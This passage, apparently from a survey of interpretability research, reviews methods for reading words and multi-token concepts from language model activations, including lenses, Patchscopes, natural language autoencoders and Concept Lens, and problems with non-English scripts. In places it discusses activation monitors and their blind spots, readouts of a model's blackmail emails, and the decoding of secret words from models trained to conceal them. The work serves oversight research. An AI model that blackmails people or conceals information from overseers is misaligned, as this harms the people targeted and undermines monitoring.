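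Qwen had the lowest recovery but lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy on a set of easy science questions, while Llama lost 35.8. Either Qwen needs fewer of the original tokens or, more likely, it represents many of them in a form this decoder misses. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more in their early layers and lost less accuracy.

To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed each word's direction w from the activations at its characters:

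h ← h − (h · w)w

Accuracy fell substantially when the interventions began in early layers but changed little when they began in later ones, presumably because the model had already used the words by then. Another experiment blocked attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other positions, between characters of the same word. For the question "What is the capital of France?", blocking it only among the letters of "France" cut the probability of "Paris" from 0.9998 to 0.18. "Rome" followed at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12, so the model still favored capitals but no longer clearly favored France's.

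### How the pieces combine

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) located the steps more precisely in Llama 2 7B. Like Gong and colleagues in their "airport" test, they split words that have their own token. They then compared the late-layer activation at the last piece with the activation for the intact word. Splitting "poor" into po · or gave nearly the same activation as the intact word, but splitting "error" into err · or did not.

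Both splits end in "or", so the model has to get the difference from the first piece. The researchers copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one. This closed 53% of the gap to the activation for "poor". The same procedure closed only about 6% of the gap between ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the model doesn't have to assemble a word from pieces.

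For pairs with the same first piece, such as fo · lder and fo · od, copying the attention output had almost no effect. The feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each position separately, mattered instead. Attention thus carries the earlier piece forward, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last piece. In words of three or more tokens, the middle positions help pass the information along.

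Kaplan and colleagues had found similar evidence by deleting the feed-forward updates that carried the whole word, in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had little effect.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. Assembly was mostly complete within one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which Llama and Gemma use, and within five to ten layers in older designs such as GPT-2.

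A model can also fail to combine a word's tokens correctly. It recognizes "advanced" when the word is split as ad · vanced, but after advance · d it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". A readout that failed to show "advanced" there would be right, because the model itself hasn't combined the tokens into that word. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe that detects such failures from early activations. Given one successful and one failed split, it ranks them correctly 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% in running text. A tool could use a similar probe to flag positions where the model has probably misread a word. However, the method needs a single-token version of the word for comparison, so it hasn't been possible to test it on rare words and names that don't have one.

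### One name, position by position

Mehta and colleagues followed the name "Layla", which their tokenizer splits into L · ay · la, and decoded the activations with Patchscopes.

| Position | Token | Text so far | Decoded unit | First layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L | none beyond the token | – |
| 2 | ay | Lay | Lay | 1 |
| 3 | la | Layla | Layla | 5 |

At the first position, the name could still be "Lucy" or "London", so no tool could find "Layla" in any layer unless earlier text pointed to it. At the second position, an accurate decoder returns "Lay", which an analyst could mistake for the English verb. The decoder can return the full name only at the third position, from layer 5 onward. Mehta and colleagues saw the same gradual merging in several languages, including Gujarati.

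A monitor that reads only the first piece of each word would therefore miss a name that the model holds one or two positions later. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model may sometimes identify a name before its last piece, as when it has read only "The", "E" and "iff" of "The Eiffel Tower". But the last piece is the safer choice, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a probing study of word identity and inflection, uses it for every split word. The last piece is easy to find when a space marks the end of a word, but harder to find in names, because "New York" may be the beginning of "New York Times".

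In Llama 2, Patchscopes worked best at layers 5 to 7 of 32, in the first third of the model, where J-lens readouts are mostly noise. It may do worse at later layers because their activations work less well as inputs to the Patchscopes prompt, not because the word has gone. Kaplan and colleagues' classifier could still separate words from nonwords at layer 20.

Token erasure may also make it harder to piece a name together by eye from a lens readout, because the last position no longer clearly represents the earlier tokens.

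All these experiments used words that appear in the text. When a model represents photosynthesis but the word is not in the text, the word has no last token to examine, so a tool has to search every position.

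## Reading out concepts that span several tokens

A description of a black hole may never use the words "black hole". To name such a concept from a model's activation, a tool needs a candidate name and a way to check that name against the activation. A token lens gets both from the unembedding matrix, but for names longer than one token, researchers need another source.

### Letting the model name its own activation

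Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, use a language model to name the concept. As in the word-repetition test described earlier, a researcher copies an activation into a placeholder in another prompt, such as the x in "The color of x is", and the model continues the text. The answer can be any length, and the method needs very little preparation. But it returns only text, so a researcher must find a direction for the concept another way to test whether the model uses it.

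The answer may also reflect the model's learned associations more than the activation. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models sentences such as "Here is a purple broccoli". (Xilin Gong led this work; Xijie Gong led the "airport" test.) They copied the activation at "broccoli" into a question asking whether x was green or purple. Models often answered "green", the colour usually associated with broccoli in text. For objects with a strong usual colour, faithfulness to the activation was 12% to 28% lower than for other objects, depending on the model. The question offered only two answers, so learned associations probably cause more errors when the model has to name a concept without being given options.

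The researchers also proposed a correction. They ask the question again with the plain word "broccoli" in place of the activation, and treat the resulting scores as a measure of habit:

corrected score = (1 + α) · score with activation − α · score with plain word

In an invented example, the activation gives "green" a score of 5 and "purple" 4, while the plain word gives them 6 and 2. With α = 1, the corrected scores are 4 for "green" and 6 for "purple", so the right answer, "purple", ranks first. The correction improved faithfulness by up to 33% in relative terms.

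### A direction for every word on a list

The researchers who developed the J-lens also built a Template Lens, which starts from a fixed list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it. The researchers run the model on these passages and average the activations at the last position. The direction for word w is then

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

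Here μ_w is the average for w, μ is the average over all words, and Σ describes how activations vary across all the passages. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot regardless of the next word, and the small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. The resulting direction separates contexts where the model is about to write w from contexts where it isn't. The number of tokens in w doesn't matter, because the passage ends before the word begins.

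In the blackmail emails, the J-lens returned "black" and "ext", while the Template Lens returned "blackmail". The Template Lens directions can also be used to change the model's answers. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". After the researchers swapped the Tchaikovsky direction for the Beethoven one, it answered "German". Making the same swap with the J-lens directions for the first token of each name didn't have this effect.

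Like the tuned lens, the Template Lens sometimes reads out the final answer without the steps before it. A few words also rank high in many texts where they are irrelevant, so the researchers deleted them from the list. The more basic problem is that the list lacks many concepts. Gong and colleagues built a version three times as large, with 38,400 entries, and it still contained only 25.7% of the concepts in their benchmark.

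### Borrowing names from stored text

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation by comparing it with activations from known text. The researchers run about three million image captions through a language model and store the activations of individual tokens with their captions. The stored activations closest to the one under study serve as its description. If the closest match is a word fragment, the caption supplies the rest of the word, so b · elf · ry becomes "belfry".

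The LatentLens paper tested the method on models that process images, where each patch of an image enters the language model as a vector with no word attached. Across 15 such models, a GPT-5 judge found an average of 68% of these vectors interpretable with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens. Preparation takes only about two hours of GPU computation per language model and 26 GB of storage. The study did not test unspoken concepts in text, or whether the matches have any bearing on the model's behaviour.

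Completing the fragment could also give false confidence. As the "Layla" example showed, the activation at a first piece usually can't contain the whole name yet. A match with the "b" of "belfry" may therefore reveal little about belfries, even though the tool prints the full word. The index also stores at most 20 contexts for each token. That is plenty for a whole-word token, but when hundreds of words share a fragment, the index will leave out most of them.

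### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

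FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance from the average activation)

Always guessing the average activation gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on Claude-written summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

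The reconstructor can also supply a direction for a phrase. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed every mention of the rabbit to a mouse, changed the related rhymes, and ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

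NLA explanations tend to get the theme right but the details wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a chronicle that did not appear in the text. This is a serious weakness for multi-token concepts, since many are names of particular people, places and works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens, and they recommend reading explanations for their themes.

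The training objective rewards statements that the reconstructor can use, whether or not they are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B that was initially trained on implausible statements. It reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as ordinary NLAs, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result by Chalnev, who developed the method independently. Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also distinguishes identifying an activation from explaining it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes preference training to reduce false statements.

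A test with a known answer was more encouraging. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. An NLA described the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and the descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

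The J-lens researchers' Oracle Lens limits the room for invention by using a reconstructor that is trained in advance to turn phrases into Template Lens directions and then frozen. A second model, the oracle, proposes about ten phrases per activation and is rewarded if a nonnegative sum of their directions comes close to that activation. The researchers suspect that the Oracle Lens invents less than an NLA because the reconstructor can't adapt to the oracle's mistakes. However, it also reconstructs much less of the activation.

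The Oracle Lens returned "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and" at an unremarkable token in the sign-off of one of the blackmail emails. These phrases include some of the relations that a list of tokens leaves out. At most positions, though, the lens's phrases just predict the upcoming text. Phrases that comment on the situation appear mainly at full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages.

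### How Concept Lens works

Gong and colleagues propose Concept Lens, which gets both the candidate names and their directions from the unmodified model. Their main example is the earlier prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon" and the unspoken concept is "black hole". The J-lens ranked "black" eighth for this prompt.

The method first proposes candidates by taking up to 60 word-like tokens from the top 100 in the J-lens list and treating each as the possible start of a name. For each token, it prompts the model with the original text, a statement that a model reading this text will think of a concept, and the token as the start of that concept. For example, the model can continue "black" to "black hole" or "black body". Each candidate can have at most four tokens, and the method keeps at most 25 candidates per layer.

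Next, each candidate needs a direction. The researchers place it in a carrier prompt, which asks the model to keep the concept in mind and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris." They read the activations during that last sentence. By then the model has read the whole phrase in order, so "black hole" and "hole black" can give different results. The sentence about Paris is the same for every candidate, so its own contribution is easy to estimate and subtract:

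v_C = Σ_t α_t (h_t(C) − μ_t)

Here h_t(C) is the activation at position t of the sentence when the candidate is C, and μ_t is the average activation at that position over 300 single-token calibration words. The weights α_t are higher at the positions where the method best reproduced the known J-lens directions of those words.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers read the carrier prompt at layer 27, but the activation in the example comes from layer 24, where the same concept may have a different direction. They therefore look for a vector v at layer 24 that has the same effect on the final activation as v_C has at layer 27. The J-lens matrices for the two layers give those effects, so the method chooses v to minimise

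|J₂₄ v − J₂₇ v_C|² + λ|v|²

The second term keeps v from becoming very large when J₂₄ maps some direction to nearly zero. As an invented example, suppose each activation is a single number, with J₂₄ = 0.5, J₂₇ = 0.8 and v_C = 1. The effect to match is 0.8, so an exact match requires v = 1.6. With the paper's setting for λ, v is about 1.58.

Finally, the method scores each candidate against the activation h from the original prompt. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, the scores are

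candidate: unit(norm(J₂₄ v)) · norm(J₂₄ h)

single token w: unit(u_w) · norm(J₂₄ h)

where u_w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and "unit" rescales a vector to length 1. Phrases and tokens therefore compete in one list, and "black hole" came first. The probability of the model writing a candidate plays no part in its score, so a familiar phrase gets no direct advantage of the kind that "green" had over "purple".

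Gong and colleagues checked the directions on the 500 split words from their "airport" test. The carrier prompt's direction was closest to the right one for 98.0% to 99.8% of the words, depending on the model. Averaging the pieces had reached at most 67%. All these words have their own token, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles rare names.

### Finding the right candidate

The main test used 2,400 prompts, or clozes, that GPT-5.5 wrote. Each one describes a concept without naming it and asks for a fact about it. The concepts' names are two to four tokens long, and over a third of them are single written words. The main measure, Rank@10, is the share of prompts for which the intended concept ranked in the top ten in at least one layer from a middle range that the researchers chose beforehand. Accepting any layer in that range is lenient, but a random ranking would succeed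 less than 0.1% of the time.

| Share of prompts, by model | Proposed, using J-lens | In top ten, using J-lens | Proposed, using R-lens | In top ten, using R-lens | In top ten, Template Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 44.3% | 63.6% | 61.9% | 19.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4% | 37.4% | 60.8% | 52.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.6% | 31.5% | 65.6% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 30.1% | 23.1% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 21.9% |
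| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4% | 46.5% | 75.5% | 61.8% | 23.5% |

Concept Lens averaged a Rank@10 of 36.6% with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the Template Lens. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts.

Most failures happen before any scoring. With the R-lens, the method never proposed the right concept for about 38% of prompts, and proposed it but ranked it too low for only about 7%. With the J-lens, the figures were about 56% and 7%. Any phrase of up to four tokens can have an entry, so the vocabulary no longer sets the limit, but the search still has to find the phrase. A good first token helps greatly, since the models completed the right name in 89.9% of cases when given the prompt and the correct first token.

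Yet the lens contributes less to the search than the method's design suggests. When Gong and colleagues let the models propose concepts from the prompt alone, the proposals included the right concept for 54% of prompts on average, compared with 62% when the R-lens supplied first tokens. For Qwen3.6 27B, the prompt alone did better, at 62% against 43% with the R-lens. The benchmark makes the concept easy to guess because every prompt contains a description of it. A prompt would not describe a model's hidden plan, so the search would probably find such a plan less often.

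The scoring depends on the activation. The researchers kept the candidates and their directions fixed but used the activation from a different prompt, which asked for the same kind of fact about another concept. The share of prompts with the original concept in the top ten fell from 61–87%, depending on the model, to 1–10%. The method also distinguishes many names that share a first token. Of 37 pairs of such names, it ranked the right name above the other on both prompts for 19 to 26, depending on the model.

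An auditor who already suspects something could skip the search and add "prompt injection" or "blackmail" to the candidates. The figures of 80% to 99% suggest this would work well when the concept is present. The test with the wrong activation suggests a false alarm rate of roughly 1% to 10% for a single layer. A monitor that raised an alarm when any of several dozen layers showed the phrase could have a higher rate.

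The model may not represent the intended concept on every prompt. It could go straight from "boundary" and "trap light" to "event horizon" without using "black hole", in which case the lens should not show "black hole". Gong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and a further experiment suggests that it matters. They rephrased 1,518 of the prompts in three ways as direct requests for an answer. With the J-lens, Rank@10 was between 43% and 56% for Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.3% to 4% for Qwen3 14B. They suggest that Qwen may not consistently form the intermediate concept when asked this way.

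The choice of layer also has a large effect. Gong and colleagues compared Concept Lens with a public Oracle Lens for Qwen3.6 27B that reads only one layer. At that layer, Concept Lens identified the right concept for 1.1% of prompts with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens, and the Oracle Lens's output mentioned it for 2.2%. The layer lies just before the range where first tokens become readable in this model, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better. But a monitor that reads only one badly chosen layer would miss almost every concept.

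Some of the most interesting readouts are of concepts that no single word names. Gong and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B two versions of a puzzle, one contradictory, and the model answered both with "Noor is the youngest". Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" near the top on the contradictory version, and ranked "youngest person" higher on the consistent one. These are selected examples, but they show why reading phrases can be useful even when the model's answer looks normal.

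### Swapping one concept for another

If the model uses the direction that Concept Lens finds, replacing it should change the answer in a predictable way. Gong and colleagues tested this on their paired prompts, which ask for the same kind of fact about two concepts. While the model processed one prompt, they removed its concept's direction from the last 12 positions and added the other concept's direction at the end. They counted a swap as clean if the other concept's answer entered the top ten and the original answer dropped out.

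| Clean swaps, by model | Concept Lens, using J-lens | Concept Lens, using R-lens | Template Lens | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2% | 43.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.2% | 42.0% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.9% | 43.2% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 15.7% | 18.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0% | 59.4% | 9.8% | 0.8% |

Removing the original direction without adding another pushed the original answer out of the top ten in more than half of the trials, but the other answer appeared there in only about 4% or 5%. The added direction therefore carries specific information about the new concept. However, reaching the top ten is easier than becoming the model's actual answer, and in most swaps on Qwen3.6 27B the new answer did not even reach the top ten.

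The Template Lens did much better in the J-lens researchers' swap tests, where its success did not fall as words got longer. Gong and colleagues used different models and prompts and built their own version of the lens, so their low figures may partly reflect how they applied it.

### Costs and weaknesses

Gong and colleagues compared the computing time needed to prepare three of the methods for Qwen3.6 27B, measured in hours on an A100, a common AI processor. Concept Lens and the Template Lens both need an existing J-lens, and the figures exclude the time needed to prepare it. The Oracle Lens figure is an extrapolation from short training runs.

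| Method | What it can name | Preparation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | Any text | Almost none | Habit can override the activation |
| Template Lens | Words on a fixed list | 20–30 A100-hours and $1,500–2,000 for 52 layers | Most names are not on the list |
| LatentLens | Words in a stored corpus | About 2 GPU-hours per language model | May complete a word from a fragment |
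| NLA | Any text | Reinforcement learning on two copies of the model | Invents details |
| Oracle Lens | Short phrases | 2,000–4,000 A100-hours for one layer | Often returns likely upcoming text |
| Concept Lens | Phrases of up to four tokens | At most 0.1 A100-hours for 52 layers | Often fails to propose the right phrase |

The time and compute needed for each reading matter more for monitoring. Concept Lens takes about four seconds to read one prompt at 52 layers, while the Template Lens takes about half a second because its directions are prepared in advance. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that this makes NLAs impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training.

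### Tests outside English

The accuracy figures for these methods come almost entirely from English. GPT-5.5's instructions for the Concept Lens benchmark specified English concepts, and Gong and colleagues drew their Template Lens list from an English dictionary. The prompts in the broccoli experiment and the captions in LatentLens were also in English. The word-repetition version of Patchscopes is a partial exception. It succeeded on 16% of words from Arabic Wikipedia, but it decodes words that are already in the text.

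Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to study an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In the five transcripts they examined, the explanations mentioned the language well before the model began to write in it. In another test, they translated finished explanations into French, and the reconstructor worked almost as well. This is evidence against a hidden code in the English wording, but it doesn't show how well an NLA reads activations from French text.

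Concept Lens would probably work poorly in languages whose words are split into many tokens. Llama 3.1 uses 11.9 tokens for an average Amharic word, and the search stops at four. Researchers could raise the limit, but the first token of such a word may be only part of a letter, which gives the search much less information than "black" does. The Template Lens avoids this problem because it reads the activation before the word begins. It would still need many natural passages for every Amharic word, and a much longer list to cover each word's different forms.

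## Inflected words and non-Latin scripts in token readouts

A lens that returns "black" for "black hole" at least gives an English reader a real word to start from. In Finnish, Chinese or Odia, the lens may return one of many inflected forms, a piece that many unrelated words share, or a third of a character. These problems have different causes, and a tokenizer that reduces one can make another worse.

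### One concept spread over many forms

A Finnish noun has dozens of forms. "House" can be talo, talon (of the house), talossa (in the house) or talosta (out of the house). Suppose a lens gives this concept a total probability of 0.30, and a monitor raises an alarm when any listed token reaches 0.1.

| Invented readout | Highest single token | Total for the concept | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: "house" at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |
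| Finnish: ten forms at 0.03 each | 0.03 | 0.30 | No |

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) applied this threshold to logit-lens readouts in 13 languages to reduce false matches, and added up the probabilities of synonyms. Adding up the probabilities of the ten Finnish forms would likewise restore the 0.30, provided someone had listed them all and each had its own token. A person reading a ranked list might instead find the ten forms filling the whole top ten, which would make the house obvious but hide every other concept.

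Splitting words can help here. If the tokenizer cut each form into "talo" plus an ending, the whole 0.30 would fall on "talo", because the lens scores only the next token. But BPE often cuts Finnish words in other places, and some stems change with the ending, as when "katu" ("street") becomes "kadun" ("of the street").

No published study seems to have measured how much probability real lenses spread over inflected forms in Turkish, Finnish or Korean. The closest work on Turkish, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), found early-layer features for roots and suffixes but did not test token readouts. A probe that read a word's dictionary form directly could avoid this problem, because it would not need a list of endings. *Model Internal Sleuthing* trained separate probes for inflection and dictionary form. On English text in Gemma 2 2B,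 accuracy for inflection stayed above 93% at every depth tested, while accuracy for the dictionary form fell from 94% at the start to 69% halfway through, then partly recovered.

### Unrelated words with the same first piece

GPT-4o's tokenizer gives the Chinese characters 骆 ("camel") and 骶 ("tailbone") the same first token (Haslett, *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, 2025). If a lens returned only that token, an analyst could not tell which character the model was about to write.

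The same ambiguity can occur between languages. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 13B translate "flower" into Malayalam written in Latin letters. The logit lens showed "push", the beginning of *pushpam*, a Malayalam word for "flower". An English-speaking analyst would probably read it as the English verb.

Researchers who already know the target word can accept partial matches. Saji and colleagues counted any beginning of the word at the first step, any part of it at the middle steps and any ending at the last. This finds more true matches, but it can also produce false ones because short pieces occur in many other words. In *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), translations that shared tokens with the source word got higher logit-lens scores in the top layers, so a high score may partly reflect overlap with the prompt.

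Shared tokens can cause errors in the model as well as in the analyst's interpretation. Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to rate how similar pairs of characters were in meaning. All three gave higher ratings to pairs with the same first token, even after Haslett accounted for how similarly people use the characters in text. If a readout seems to mix up camels and tailbones, part of the error might therefore come from the model itself.

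### Bytes that nobody can read

In UTF-8, every Odia character starts with the byte E0, as does every character in the main Hindi, Tamil and Thai scripts. A model with Mistral's Tekken tokenizer has to write Odia one byte at a time. At the start of an Odia word, a lens could therefore recover at most E0 from the word's spelling, which isn't enough to identify the script.

Larger fragments can be just as unreadable. GPT-4's tokenizer splits 茶 ("tea") into E8 8C and B6, and 茎 ("stem") into E8 8C and 8E. None of these pieces can be displayed as a character. Software can join the pieces after the model writes them, but not if the model never writes the word.

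This problem also affects which readouts get published. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) illustrated their findings with Llama 2 13B because its tokenizer has single tokens for the characters of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. They say Llama 3's tokenizer splits these characters into byte-level pieces, which makes the lens output hard to follow. Readers who see only the clear examples may overestimate how well a lens works on newer models.

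Whole characters can still be ambiguous between languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to models reasoning in Japanese. It reported only English and non-English shares, because Japanese and Chinese have too many characters in common to be separated by token.

### Latin spellings of non-Latin words

Saji and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on non-Latin scripts. They asked models to translate words, repeat them or fill in blanks in sentences, and applied the logit lens to the last ten layers. When Llama 2 7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, pieces of the Latin spelling "darwaza" appeared before the Hindi characters. The researchers call this latent romanization.

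Romanized pieces appeared in six of the seven languages the researchers measured: Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian. The exception was Chinese, perhaps because its characters do not spell out sounds and models see plenty of Chinese text. Individual examples in Greek, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic looked similar, but the researchers did not count romanized pieces in those languages.

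Romanized pieces were uncommon and mostly appeared late in the word. In translations by Gemma 2 9B, they passed the 0.1 threshold at a given layer in 0 to 1% of cases at the word's first token and in up to 20% at its last. A monitor with a list of romanized words would therefore miss most cases, especially before the model began to write the word.

Gurgurov and colleagues found romanized pieces more often when models transliterated words, for example from Malayalam into Cyrillic or Greek letters. This is less surprising because transliteration depends on how a word sounds, and Latin letters are a common way to write sounds. For the Malayalam word for "tiger", kaduva, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari characters.

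These readouts don't prove that the model spells the word in Latin letters as an intermediate step. The activation might represent the word's sound, with Latin tokens as the closest entries in the vocabulary. Gurgurov and colleagues treat the readouts as evidence of what can be decoded, not of what causes the output.

Experiments that change activations show more clearly that meaning and script are partly separate. Saji and colleagues took activations from prompts containing a word in either its native script or Latin letters, and inserted them into a different translation prompt. The model produced the inserted concept almost equally well in both cases. Gurgurov and colleagues changed only the script of Llama 3.1 8B's responses, by replacing the outputs of five attention heads with outputs from a run in Devanagari. Responses that would have been in Latin letters switched to Devanagari on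 all 70 test prompts.

If a model's output shifts to the target script late, native-script words should be rare in middle-layer readouts even when the model is processing the concept correctly. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tested this without matching words, by adding up the probability of all tokens in each script. In translations from English to Russian, the total for Cyrillic stayed at 5% to 10% through layer 23, then reached 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. The total for Chinese characters also began to rise at layer 24. Inflection cannot explain the delay, because the Cyrillic total included every form of every word.

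There is much less evidence on African languages. Apart from the Amharic examples, the closest study is *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026), which compared activations in Gemma 4 31B across nine African languages, including Swahili, Zulu and Amharic. It examined how the activations relate to one another, not which tokens a lens returns. No study has yet measured how often a lens returns the right concept in any African language.

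### Fewer tokens are not always better

A larger vocabulary would let a lens return more whole words, but Haslett's main experiments on Chinese suggest that it can also hide information from the model.

Many Chinese characters contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" and "stem", for example, both contain the radical for "grass". The designers of the character encoding arranged characters by radical, so characters with the same radical often begin with the same bytes. A model can learn the radical from these bytes when a character is split into several tokens, but has to learn it some other way when the character is a single token.

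Haslett compared characters that are one token with characters that are three single-byte tokens. In one task, the models had to say whether two characters shared a radical. In another, they had to pick the outsider from five characters, four of which shared a radical. The table gives the average probability of the right answer for pairs that did share a radical and for groups with a real outsider.

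| Task and model | One token | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shared radical, GPT-4 | 22% | 99% |
| Shared radical, GPT-4o | 43% | over 99% |
| Odd one out, GPT-4 | 41% | 99% |
| Odd one out, GPT-4o | 59% | over 99% |

Familiarity cannot explain the gap, because the one-token characters were more common. But three-token characters with the same radical nearly always share their first byte, so a model could do well on them just by matching tokens. GPT-4o also splits very few characters into three tokens, which left only 17 such pairs with a shared radical and 9 odd-one-out groups.

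The tasks also test knowledge of a character's parts more than its meaning. A model can represent the meaning of 星 ("star") without encoding that it contains the radical for "sun". Giving a character its own token makes it easier to read out with a lens, even if the model then encodes less about the character's parts.

Haslett found a related effect with word endings in 12 European languages. The French verbs portons, sortons, perdons and nichons all end in the GPT-4 token "ons". Entrons has the same grammatical ending, but its last token is "rons". GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked words like entrons as the odd one out 34% of the time, compared with about 20%, the chance rate, for words whose last token matched. Llama 3.1 picked them 26% of the time. Although models assemble split words in their early layers, the position of the split still affects how they group words. The effect was not significant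 in Finnish for GPT-4o or Llama, but the Finnish samples were small, with 11 groups per condition for GPT-4o.

### Fragmentation or too little training text?

Languages whose words split into many tokens usually have little training text. If a lens misses a concept in Amharic, the tokenizer may have no single token for it, or the model may lack the concept because it was trained on too little Amharic. Comparing existing models does not separate these causes. Somide found that Llama 3.1 splits Amharic into far more tokens than Gemma 4 does, but the two models also differ in their training text and design. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) holds more constant by comparing Serbian in two scripts, but Gemma's tokenizer uses nearly the same number of tokens for both, so there is little difference in splitting to test.

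Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, came closest to separating the two causes. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with tokenizers trained on equal amounts of each language. They varied the share of English in the models' training data from 20% to 90% and divided the rest equally among the other four languages. They examined the models' representations with cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but also show how features in one layer affect later layers.

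In one test, models had to give the opposite of "men". When the training data was 90% English and 2.5% Arabic, a group of features for men and women was present in most other languages but missing in Arabic. It appeared when Arabic made up 12.5% of the data. The tokenizer was the same, so the difference came from the training data. When the researchers added the missing features to the activations, the model gave the right answer in Arabic.

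In the model trained on equal shares of all five languages, Arabic still performed poorly. Its words took 1.97 tokens on average and 89% of its tokens were meaningless fragments, compared with 1.53 tokens and 58% for English. For example, the tokenizer split al-radar ("the radar") into al-r · ad · ar. The first few layers had to reassemble such words. By the middle layers, Arabic shared features with the other languages, but the connections from its tokens to the features needed for the answer were weaker. Languages whose words were split into more tokens tended to have weaker connections (r = −0.82).

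In these models, too little text could leave a concept missing, while heavy splitting seemed to leave it present but weak. A weak concept would rank lower, so splitting could worsen a lens's readout even in the middle layers, in addition to leaving the lens with no token to return. But a correlation across five languages is weak evidence, and Arabic differs from English in more than its token count. The models were also small, with at most 178 million parameters.

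More training can partly compensate for a tokenizer that splits words poorly. When Harrasse and colleagues trained a model further on Arabic or German without changing the tokenizer, the model became better at assembling words in its early layers. Further training on Chinese had the opposite effect, which they suggest reflects more memorization.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models, each with about a billion parameters, on the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Farsi and Italian text but with different tokenizers. They measured how much accuracy each model lost when questions contained typing errors, missing accents and similar changes. The average number of tokens per word did not explain which models lost the most. The model with an English-only tokenizer of 32,000 tokens lost the least accuracy, 17% on average. The model that read single bytes lost 22%, and the one with Llama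 3.2's tokenizer lost 26%.

Every model received the same number of tokens, so models with shorter tokens were trained on less text. The byte model got about 100 gigabytes, and the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer got 471. When the researchers trained four of the models on equal amounts of text, they found that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness.

These results concern accuracy, and no one seems to have compared lens readouts across the 14 models. Since the models are public, researchers could give them all the same Turkish prompts and check which concepts a lens, a probe and the model's answers reveal. If the probe did equally well on every model but the lens did worse on models whose tokenizers split words into more pieces, the vocabulary would be the likely cause.

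### A readout whose vocabulary is bytes

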